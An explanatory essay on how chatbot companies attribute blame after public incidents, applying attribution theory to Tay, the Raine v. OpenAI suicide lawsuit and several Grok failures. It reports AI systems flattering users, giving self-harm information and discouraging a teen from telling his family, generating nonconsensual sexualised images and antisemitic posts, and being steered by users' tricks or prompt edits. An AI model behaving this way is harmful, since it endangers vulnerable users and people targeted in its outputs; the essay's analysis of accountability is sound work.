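# How companies attribute blame in public chatbot incidents and what that does to learning

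## What is a chatbot incident, and how can an explanation of one be classified?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now in public use run on large language models, neural networks trained on huge collections of text until they can answer almost any request in fluent prose. Companies offer them as general assistants and companions, or put them on websites and helplines to deal with the public. Some have harmed people. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

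When a case like this becomes public, the company behind the chatbot may explain it by pointing to the user, the model, a recent update, an employee or one of its own decisions. A statement that names who or what caused an incident is an attribution. An attribution influences who takes the blame. It also draws attention to one part of the product and away from the rest, which may affect what the company repairs.

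### Which events count as incidents

Richards and colleagues studied the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports about AI failures. Its editors define an incident broadly as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Because the harm need only be alleged, an event can enter the archive on a plausible argument that harm occurred, before anyone has established the cause and despite a company's denial.

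The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a definition that is stricter in one respect. It requires harm that has actually happened and classes near misses separately as "AI hazards" (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The definition is otherwise broad. It counts damage to mental health as damage to health, which matters for chatbots because they affect people mainly through conversation. It also counts misuse, deliberate or not, and use outside the intended purpose as "use" of the system, so an event can still be an incident even if the company is right that somebody misused its chatbot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that recent laws mostly require reporting only for much more serious events.

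Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure, or one model that harms people in many separate places, should count as one incident or many. For a chatbot, the answer can bias the search for a cause. Treating each harmful conversation as its own incident draws attention to differences between users, while investigators who group the conversations are more likely to notice what they share, such as a recent update.

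Two kinds of organisation can be held accountable for an incident: the developer, which built all or part of the AI system, and the deployer, which offers it to the public. They are often the same company, but a retailer or an airline may run its customer-service chatbot on another firm's model.

### Where a chatbot can fail

The model is only one part of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

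Developers first train a network on billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and rewarding those answers teaches the model to flatter. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had this effect. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to show how hard causes are to find, even for the company that built the model. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, caused the problem in combination.

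The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company gives the model before any user writes to it. An edit takes minutes and can affect every conversation. In May 2025, a modified prompt led Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions.

Many chatbots also fetch material into the conversation, such as web pages, company documents or a customer's order history. This material can be wrong, missing or hostile, as when somebody hides instructions for the model in a web page (an attack known as prompt injection). The resulting failures are easy to mistake for failures of the model. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) classifies 150 incidents in working systems that combine a model with other components, and puts only 20.7% of them under text generation. Document retrieval accounts for 25.3%,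 outside tools for 19.3%, and the coordination and joining of components for the rest. At one company, a scheduled job re-indexed the stored documents with a new method of turning text into numbers, while incoming questions still went through the old method. Search works by comparing the two sets of numbers, so the mismatch made retrieval worse. With poor retrieval, the model tends to invent more, because it is building a coherent answer from incoherent material. An observer would see a chatbot making things up, but the index would need fixing. The percentages describe engineering failures in one collection, so they are a poor guide to how often each part harms the public.

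The product also has features such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, memory of earlier conversations, and the code that assembles the model's input. The company's procedures are also involved. Staff test the system before release, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Managers decide whether to release it anyway, sometimes under pressure to move fast. After release, the company monitors the system and makes corrections. Automated monitoring misses many problems. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

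Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in aviation and other industries, and place the AI system's own error (such as a misread request or a bad choice of action) nearest to the harm in a chain of causes. That error arises from how people built the system and from the conditions in which it ran. If a malicious web page tricks a chatbot into sending out private data, both the page and the developer's failure to screen what the chatbot reads are contributing factors. A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful, and different people can correct each one. Saying that the model made a mistake is therefore often true but explains little about why the incident happened.

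### Cause, blame, liability and repair

Public statements about chatbot incidents tend not to distinguish between cause, blame, liability and the duty to repair. The cause is what made the incident happen. Blame is a judgement of a person or group for their part in it. Liability is a legal obligation, usually to pay. The duty to repair is what the company owes afterwards to the people harmed and to those the same flaw could harm next.

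In *A Theory of Blame*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish blame from anger and from judging an event to be bad. People can be angry at the weather, or call an event bad, without holding anybody responsible. Blame needs a target and reasons that justify it, so someone who says "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" has broken the rules of blaming.

To establish liability under American negligence law, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise it, a claimant generally has to show a duty, a breach of it, a factual cause, a sufficient legal connection between the breach and the injury, and damage. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, so a court must trace responsibility to a human being or a company. The same finding of fault can lead to different payments under different rules. If a jury finds the victim 1% to blame for a $100,000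 loss, the victim can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence, which bars any claimant who shares the fault. Strict product liability does not require proof of negligence, and the European Union is due to apply it to AI products released from December 9, 2026.

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) sorts the reactions to 1,060 AI incidents by their goals: acknowledgment, attribution, remedy and reform. A refund is a remedy and a redesigned algorithm is a reform. A company can provide either kind of repair without the other, or both without naming a cause. It can also use evidence about cause to argue about blame. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, it published vehicle logs that suggested driver error. Such logs may show what the driver did, but they cannot establish whether the carmaker should have expected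 drivers to do it.

### Six kinds of explanation

Company explanations of chatbot incidents fall into six groups, according to what the company names:

- **The user**, who broke the terms, ignored a warning or sought out the harmful answer.
- **The model**, which made an error of a kind that the company presents as normal for the technology.
- **A faulty change**, such as an update, a bug or an edited system prompt.
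- **A person or supplier**, for example an employee who broke the rules or the outside firm that developed the model.
- **The company's own design and deployment decisions**: what it trained the model to do, how it tested the product, when it released it.
- **Nothing**, because the company denies that its chatbot played any causal role.

One statement can contain several of these, so each claim is classified separately. The categories can also overlap. A bad update is a faulty change if the company describes the update itself, and a deployment decision if it describes the choice to release it. The label reflects only the company's description. To test whether that description holds up, it helps to ask whether the company controlled the named cause and whether removing that cause would prevent the next incident.

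In psychology, Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, looked for the properties shared by the causes that people give for success and failure. He and his colleagues had started in 1971 with two properties, locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person) and stability (whether it lasts). They classified ability as internal and stable, effort as internal and unstable, task difficulty as external and stable, and luck as external and unstable. But mood is also internal and unstable, and people can't simply decide to change it as they can effort. This led to a third property, controllability. Most of the seven statistical studies that Weiner tabulated found each of the three properties in people's own judgements, so the properties probably reflect how people think about causes and not only how a theorist classifies them.

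Controllability affects blame because people rarely blame someone for what could not have been otherwise. In a later review, Weiner (2018) points out that a cause outside one party's control may be within another's. For example, a student cannot control a teacher's unfairness, but the teacher can. Stability affects what people expect to happen next. Earlier research attributed this effect to locus, but Weiner argues that it confused locus with stability because ability is both internal and stable. A company can therefore accept that a fault was its own and still reassure people if the fault sounds temporary, as in "Monday's update was faulty and we have reversed it."

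But Weiner's properties describe how people perceive causes, and he concedes that perceptions vary. A lack of effort may look temporary in one student and like lasting laziness in another. Similarly, a bad update may be a single mistake, or it may come from a habit of releasing updates with too little testing. Such a habit is a design flaw in the broad sense, meaning a weakness in how the company trains, builds, tests or releases its system that can cause many incidents.

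According to Malle and colleagues, people judge blame in a set order. They first notice that an event has violated a norm, then ask whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, they weigh the agent's reasons. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it. Most chatbot incidents are unintentional, since companies seldom want their products to hurt anyone.

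The accused can also mount a defence at every step. They can deny the event, deny having caused it, justify an intentional act with good reasons, or excuse an unintentional one as unpreventable. Such defences are normal; in one study that Malle and colleagues cite, people contested 95% of the complaints made to them directly. Some defences are weak, though. "I didn't mean it" only moves the discussion to what the speaker should and could have prevented. "I had no idea" tends to fail unless the speaker made some effort to find out. A company that says it never expected a certain use can likewise be asked whether it tried to find out, and misuse is foreseeable when a careful company would have expected it.

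The path model has some support in AI cases. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants, acting as mock jurors, fictional accidents involving generative AI. When participants thought one party had more obligation or capacity than another to prevent the harm, they assigned that party at least as much fault in 84.0% of comparisons, compared with 57.6% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault. The model did much worse at predicting that similarly placed parties would receive similar shares, so it predicts the order of fault better than the amounts. Although no court offers the option, about 36% of participants also assigned some fault to the AI system itself.

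### A worked example

The statement below is invented, as are the company and the incident. In the incident, a user asked a general-purpose assistant about a prescribed medicine, stopped taking it on the assistant's advice, and went to hospital.

| Sentence in the constructed statement | Kind of explanation | Weiner's properties, as presented | Place in Malle's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have seen no evidence that the answer led to the hospital stay." | Denial of causal role | None | Denies causality |
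| "The user kept rephrasing a question that the assistant had declined, which our terms forbid." | User | External, temporary, under the user's control | Moves causality to another agent |
| "Like every language model, ours sometimes makes mistakes." | Model | Internal to the product, lasting, uncontrollable | Denies capacity to prevent |
| "An update on Monday had switched off a filter for medical advice." | Faulty change | Internal, temporary, controllable | Admits causality, implies no intent |
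| "An engineer had skipped a required review." | Person | Internal to the company, temporary, under the engineer's control | Narrows the agent to one employee |
| "We released the update without testing it in long conversations." | Own decision | Internal, controllable, possibly lasting | Concedes capacity to prevent |
| "We have restored the filter and refunded the user." | None: reform and remedy | None | Follows blame |

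The user's persistence was foreseeable misuse, even though it looks like the cause furthest from the company's control. The company had written a rule against rephrasing, so it knew that people do this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rephrasing as a way users still sometimes get harmful answers out of protected systems. Banning this one user would not stop others from trying. The remark about language models is accurate but incomplete, because the company chose to put an error-prone model where people would ask it about medicines and also controlled whether to add safeguards.

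Restoring the filter prevents a repeat of the same failure, but it doesn't stop a later update from disabling another safeguard. Disciplining the engineer has a similar limit if the release system lets anyone skip a review. The sentence about testing comes closest to describing a root cause, which is a contributing factor that, if corrected, prevents similar incidents as well as a repeat of this one. However, the company announces no change to how it tests updates.

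Outsiders could ask the assistant about medicines to see whether the filter works again. But they would need internal records to learn whether the engineer skipped a review and whether managers had let others do so before. Sidhu and colleagues count approval and escalation procedures, along with technical logs, among the evidence needed to investigate causes.

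## When do companies blame users?

Microsoft blamed users in 2016, when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. OpenAI blamed a user in court in 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death. In January 2026, Elon Musk and his platform X blamed the people who asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Users' messages were part of all three incidents, so none of these explanations is simply false. The dispute is over whether the company should have expected those messages and what it could have done about them.

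### Tay and the "coordinated attack"

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016 as an experiment in conversation between people and software. Motherboard reported that in less than 24 hours Tay was posting racist tweets, including some that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

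Microsoft at first blamed only users for Tay's failure, then a day later also admitted a gap in its own preparation. On Thursday, March 24, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published an apology. He still described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but he added that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The company took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

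Lee did not say how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many observers believed users typed "repeat after me" and that Tay repeated the next phrase and added it to its vocabulary. If they were right, the attackers needed no technical skill, because they were using a function that worked as Microsoft had built it. Repetition may not explain all of Tay's remarks, since eWeek described Tay as moving on to inflammatory remarks of its own. Outsiders also cannot tell from the two statements how many people took part or how far they coordinated.

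Lee defended Microsoft by pointing to XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that the company had run in China without this kind of abuse. The comparison helps explain why Microsoft felt ready, but it is weak evidence that the abuse was unforeseeable because, as Motherboard objected, Twitter was already known for abusive language.

Lee's apology also covers only one missed attack. A company can fix one vulnerability without asking why strangers on a hostile platform could shape what its chatbot said in public. Still, Lee conceded more than some critics expected. Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph had predicted that Microsoft would start a debate about how hateful Twitter users were.

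### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his ChatGPT conversations when they searched his devices, and on August 26 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and offered to help him write a farewell letter. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The choices they list include a memory of personal details that was on by default, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery, and replies that kept the conversation going. They also allege that OpenAI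 compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google event.

Much of their case rests on records from OpenAI's own software. The company's moderation system scores messages for risk. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory included Adam's age, 16. The system never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. The last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

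These figures come from the plaintiff, and some need careful interpretation. A flag shows that software scored a message, but not that any employee read it. The complaint also counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but ChatGPT's count could include replies urging him to call a suicide hotline. The steep rise in flags is better evidence because it suggests a worsening pattern that a check across conversations might have caught.

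On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a general account of its safeguards. It refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam, and it does not blame users. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a person first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, the programs that decide what to block, sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. Both weaknesses resemble what the Raines describe, including the 0% score. However, OpenAI rejected another part of their case, stating that it does not aim to hold people's attention.

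OpenAI answered the lawsuit three months later, in November. In the filing, as quoted by Futurism, it argued that to the extent that anyone can attribute a "cause" to the event, the harm resulted at least in part from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, under which users may not ask for advice about self-harm and, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports, should not treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. OpenAI thus questioned whether ChatGPT caused the death at all, and blamed the user in case a court finds a cause. Defendants often plead alternatives like this, so the argument is poor evidence of what OpenAI's engineers think happened.

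The company also made two factual claims, according to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's summary of the case. It said that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam more than 100 times to seek help from crisis services or people he trusted, and that he had significant risk factors for self-harm before he used it. OpenAI's post *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats". The company had given the court the transcripts under seal, out of concern for privacy. By December 17, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

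Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". Insurance Journal (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* carries a longer version of his reply. In it, Edelson said that OpenAI had twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm, and that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

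The complaint itself gives some support to the claim about earlier risk. It quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He could have died without ChatGPT, and nobody can know whether he would have. But earlier risk does not rule out a second contributing factor. A chatbot's encouragement can make a death more likely because the person is already vulnerable.

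The 100 referrals are harder to interpret than either side suggests. They are evidence that the safeguards worked many times, but they also mean that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and kept talking, which is the pattern OpenAI had described in August. Fortune (2025), summarising the lawsuit, reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. To judge how reliable the safeguards were, we would also need the number and dates of the bad answers.

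The least convincing word in OpenAI's filing is "unforeseeable". OpenAI wrote in its August post that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. That was about two years before Adam's death, so the company had expected people to ask for them. It could argue more plausibly that it had not foreseen how the safeguards would weaken over thousands of messages. In the post, OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of this weakness "over time". If its engineers knew of it before April 2025, that argument fails, and only internal records can show when they knew.

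No trial has resolved these points. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, and that the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

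### Grok and the photographs of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to alter photographs that other people had posted. Grok is built into X and replies publicly, so anyone could ask it to put a stranger in a bikini and everyone could see the result. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes the case of Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, who had posted a picture of herself in a red dress with her cat. She saw users asking Grok to alter the picture but ignored them because she assumed it would not comply. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating. When she protested, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

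Reuters reviewed public requests made to Grok over ten minutes at midday on January 2 and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, most of them targeting young women. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with another seven, or 27% of the attempts. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so the other 74 may not all have been refusals.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, later estimated that Grok made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas and judged that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

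Musk's companies gave inconsistent responses. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) reported that a January 2 post from Grok's account cited lapses in safeguards. A chatbot writes that account's posts, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI endorsed the explanation. xAI answered journalists' requests for comment with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Musk responded to some of the bikini pictures with laughing emojis.

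On January 3, a day after India's government ordered X to remove unlawful content, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He was replying to a user who had compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*. X's Safety account repeated the warning, extended it to anyone "prompting" Grok, and promised to remove illegal material, suspend accounts and work with the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM [child sexual abuse material]; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the statement included no apology and announced no changes to Grok.

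The warning has a sound basis, because users chose the targets and typed the requests, sometimes after a victim had objected, and they deserve blame for that. India demanded that X act against offending users, and Malaysia's regulator began investigating some of them.

The statement covers only illegal content, so it did not help women whose edited pictures were legal where they lived. The comparison with a pen is also flawed because Grok, unlike a pen, had limits that xAI had set. Reuters counted seven cases in which Grok complied only partly, for example by editing a picture to show a woman in her underwear but going no further.

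There is strong evidence that xAI could have expected the abuse. In August 2025, child-safety and civil-society groups warned the company in a letter that it was one small step from releasing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, told Reuters that xAI's image generator had been "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". Programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but they were mostly on obscure websites and took some effort or payment to use. X made the same thing free and easy. xAI had also given its image generator a "spicy mode" for adult content, as Chan (2026) describes in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

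### Does misuse excuse the company?

Some users deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave, sharing tricks and persisting after it refuses. A company can't anticipate everything they might type, so it would be unfair to treat each success as proof of negligence. Blaming users may also deter others if the threat of punishment is credible. How far these arguments excuse a company depends on what it means by foreseeing a use.

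Nobody can foresee a particular person's plan. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, from Law360, reports that OpenAI makes this argument in another case, a woman's lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman intended. Lee's phrase "this specific attack" is similarly narrow. Any event is unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail and foreseeable if it is described as loosely as "someone will misuse it," and neither description helps an engineer.

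A fairer test is whether the company could have foreseen the problem in enough detail to act on it. Microsoft could have expected strangers to try to make Tay say vile things, and filtered what the account posted, without predicting the words "repeat after me". OpenAI could have expected some teenagers to talk about suicide for weeks, and tested its safeguards in conversations of that length, without knowing about Adam. xAI had a warning that described the same use of Grok that later caused the problem. By this standard, the excuse of unforeseeability is strongest for Tay, which was released in 2016 with few precedents, and very weak for Grok.

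Terms of service do not change this result, because banning a use is evidence that the company foresaw it. The ban may still be useful as notice, and it gives the company grounds to close an account. But it protects users only if they read it and are able to follow it, which is a lot to expect of a 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis.

Terms of use also can't settle the complaints of people who never accepted them as users of the tool. According to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), X's new terms, in force from January 15, 2026, made users responsible for the AI content they create, but Yukari had created none. Erika Hilton, a Brazilian lawmaker who reported Grok and X to prosecutors, said that no terms of use can transfer a person's right to their own image.

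The user and the design can both contribute to an incident. Grok's pictures required both users' requests and a feature that edited strangers' photographs on demand, but the feature was easier to remove. If the rate that Reuters observed had held for an hour, X would have faced about 600 attempts, and it could have punished the users only after the pictures were public. One change to Grok would have blocked all of those attempts. In its filing, OpenAI also allows for shared causes by claiming that Adam's use caused the harm "in whole or in part". Whether misuse reduces what a company must pay is a separate legal question.

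A company that hosts a chatbot still controls it after people start using it, whereas a pen maker has no control over a pen once it is sold. Every request passes through the company's computers, and it can filter the answers, alter the model or switch the service off. This continuing control is a reason to hold the company responsible for more than what it could foresee at launch, because once it learns of an unexpected use, leaving the product unchanged is a decision.

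Microsoft used that control quickly and took Tay offline within about a day, but xAI did not. Chan found that Grok was still producing such images on January 6, four days after the Reuters count. The company announced a technical block on January 14, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). In the twelve days between the count and the block, blaming users meant blaming them for a risk that xAI knew of and could have removed. The period was longer in Adam's case, with flags rising for about four months, but it is uncertain whether anyone at OpenAI knew of them.

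This argument does not apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Control over private conversations can also intrude on users' privacy. OpenAI's August post says that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and it describes human review only for users who plan to harm others. Automatic intervention would also affect many people who are in no danger. The Raines cite OpenAI's statement that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but an error rate of 0.2% would still mean two million mistakes in a billion messages.

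Privacy is a good reason not to act drastically on a single flag, but a much weaker reason to do nothing after 377 flags on one account, when the system had stored the user's age. The privacy objection hardly applies to Grok, because the requests and the pictures were both public.

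## When do companies blame the model, a faulty update, an employee or a supplier?

Instead of blaming users, a company can accept that an incident was its own fault but confine that fault to the model, a recent update, an employee or a supplier. These explanations are easier to believe because they contain an admission, and they are often at least partly true. They also suggest a quick repair, such as deleting a bad instruction, but may leave out what allowed the failure. In 2025, xAI gave such explanations for three Grok incidents within five months.

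### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February, a few days after xAI released Grok 3, users of X asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and how it had reached its answer. They found that its system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and blamed an employee. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying that the employee made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved.

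Users could check some of this, because they had seen the instruction themselves and xAI withdrew it after they complained. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI already had a review step and it had failed. He still concluded that "the system is working as it should" and said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt included a rule against displaying it. Babuschkin replied that this rule only kept the text from appearing in answers by accident.

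Babuschkin's remark about culture is the least convincing part of his explanation. That same week, Grok had generated answers saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI had stopped them with a quick addition to the prompt. An employee who then edited the prompt to prevent another embarrassing answer was using the company's own method. The Decoder found that by April Grok had again stopped naming the two men, in two versions of the model and however the site phrased the question. The site took this as a sign that xAI had made the change on purpose. If so, the company had objected more to how the employee made the edit than to its effect. Babuschkin did not say what staff were allowed to do about political answers that displeased the owner, or who decided.

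At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about baseball and television with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied on the same topic. Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said someone had "circumvented" its code review, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025).

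The technical half of this explanation is well supported. Golbeck pointed out that a chatbot's answers normally vary at random, whereas Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever she or anyone else asked. A standing instruction would have that effect. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two other computer scientists also suspected the system prompt, because editing it is the quickest way to change what a chatbot says.

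xAI did not identify anyone as responsible. CNN reported that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", but the words it quoted came from a reply written by Grok, and a chatbot is an unreliable source on events inside the company that runs it. xAI did not answer when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed the employee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether this person acted alone.

Review had now failed twice in less than three months, once because reviewers overlooked an edit and once because someone bypassed them. Both edits pushed Grok towards answers that suited Musk, who was born in South Africa and had often made similar claims about it. This is not evidence that he asked for either edit, but "one person acted against our values" is a weak explanation because it doesn't account for why both unapproved edits suited him.

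xAI's promises in May were better than its explanation. The company said that it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures treat access to the prompt as the problem, and would apply to any employee, although they did not prevent a worse incident in July.

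### Sixteen hours in July

On July 4, 2025, after complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media", Musk announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". Over the holiday weekend, xAI edited the public prompt to tell Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated.

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how one exchange began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok treated the surname as part of a pattern among Jews. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

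xAI apologised on July 12 and gave a much more detailed account than before, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had changed code "upstream" of the bot, that is, code that prepares the model's input. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They stayed active for 16 hours, until the company switched Grok off on X. All this, xAI wrote in a passage reproduced by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), was "independent of the underlying language model".

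To find the harmful instructions, xAI ran what engineers call ablations: they remove one piece at a time and see whether the behaviour disappears. The company named three:

- A statement that Grok is blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- An order to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and to answer in the same vein.
- An order to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the original post had already said.

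None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but they could still have led Grok to both. When somebody tags Grok on X, the model works from the system prompt, the post and the conversation around it. The instruction to reflect a post's tone is harmless when the post is a picture of a cat, but when the post is a racist joke, following it means writing another racist joke. Permission to offend removes a reason to hold back. The third line calls for a lively answer that doesn't restate the post, so the easiest way to comply in a hateful thread may be to go further than the last person did. Grok's answer then becomes part of the thread, so the next answer has a more extreme tone to match.

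xAI described part of this process when it said that the lines made Grok reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. CBS News reported a pattern that fits. Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified the person it called Steinberg, then went back to antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

Musk gave other causes. On July 9, Axios reported, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which puts part of the blame on the users who manipulated it. He later mentioned "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer, which is close to xAI's version. On the day of the apology, he wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025) that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but had failed because "there is too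 much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying language model, which xAI had just ruled out as the cause.

All three causes may have contributed, with the old instructions triggering the behaviour, the model's tendency to comply letting users steer it, and its training data supplying the material. But they require different repairs. xAI could delete the instructions in minutes, while Musk was already promising a better foundation model. Officially blaming the instructions was also more reassuring, because that cause was temporary.

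Some evidence supports the claim that the model was not involved. The blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that, by all reports, the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, did not behave like this. If both versions ran on the same model, something other than the model must explain the difference. But they may have run on different models. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read passes on a suggestion from Wyatt Walls, who experiments with language models, that the public account was running the next model, Grok 4, before its launch. Walls's evidence is that Grok identified strongly with Musk that week and once answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk.

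Before xAI published its account, people suspected the new prompt line about politically incorrect claims. Thezvi did not believe that this line alone could have done so much damage, and was confident that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have reacted to it in this way. He thought xAI had probably also given the model extra training. His objection also weakens xAI's claim, because the company blamed similar lines. The effect of a prompt depends on the model. Even if the update did not change the trained model, a model that praises Hitler when prompted to match the tone of a thread has a weakness that another prompt could expose.

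Outsiders can partly test xAI's explanation. The New York Times later gave Grok the system prompts that xAI had used at various times and compared its answers to 41 political questions, according to The Decoder. Reporters could test the blamed lines in the same way, but they could not reconstruct the code that added them or see how xAI had trained the model.

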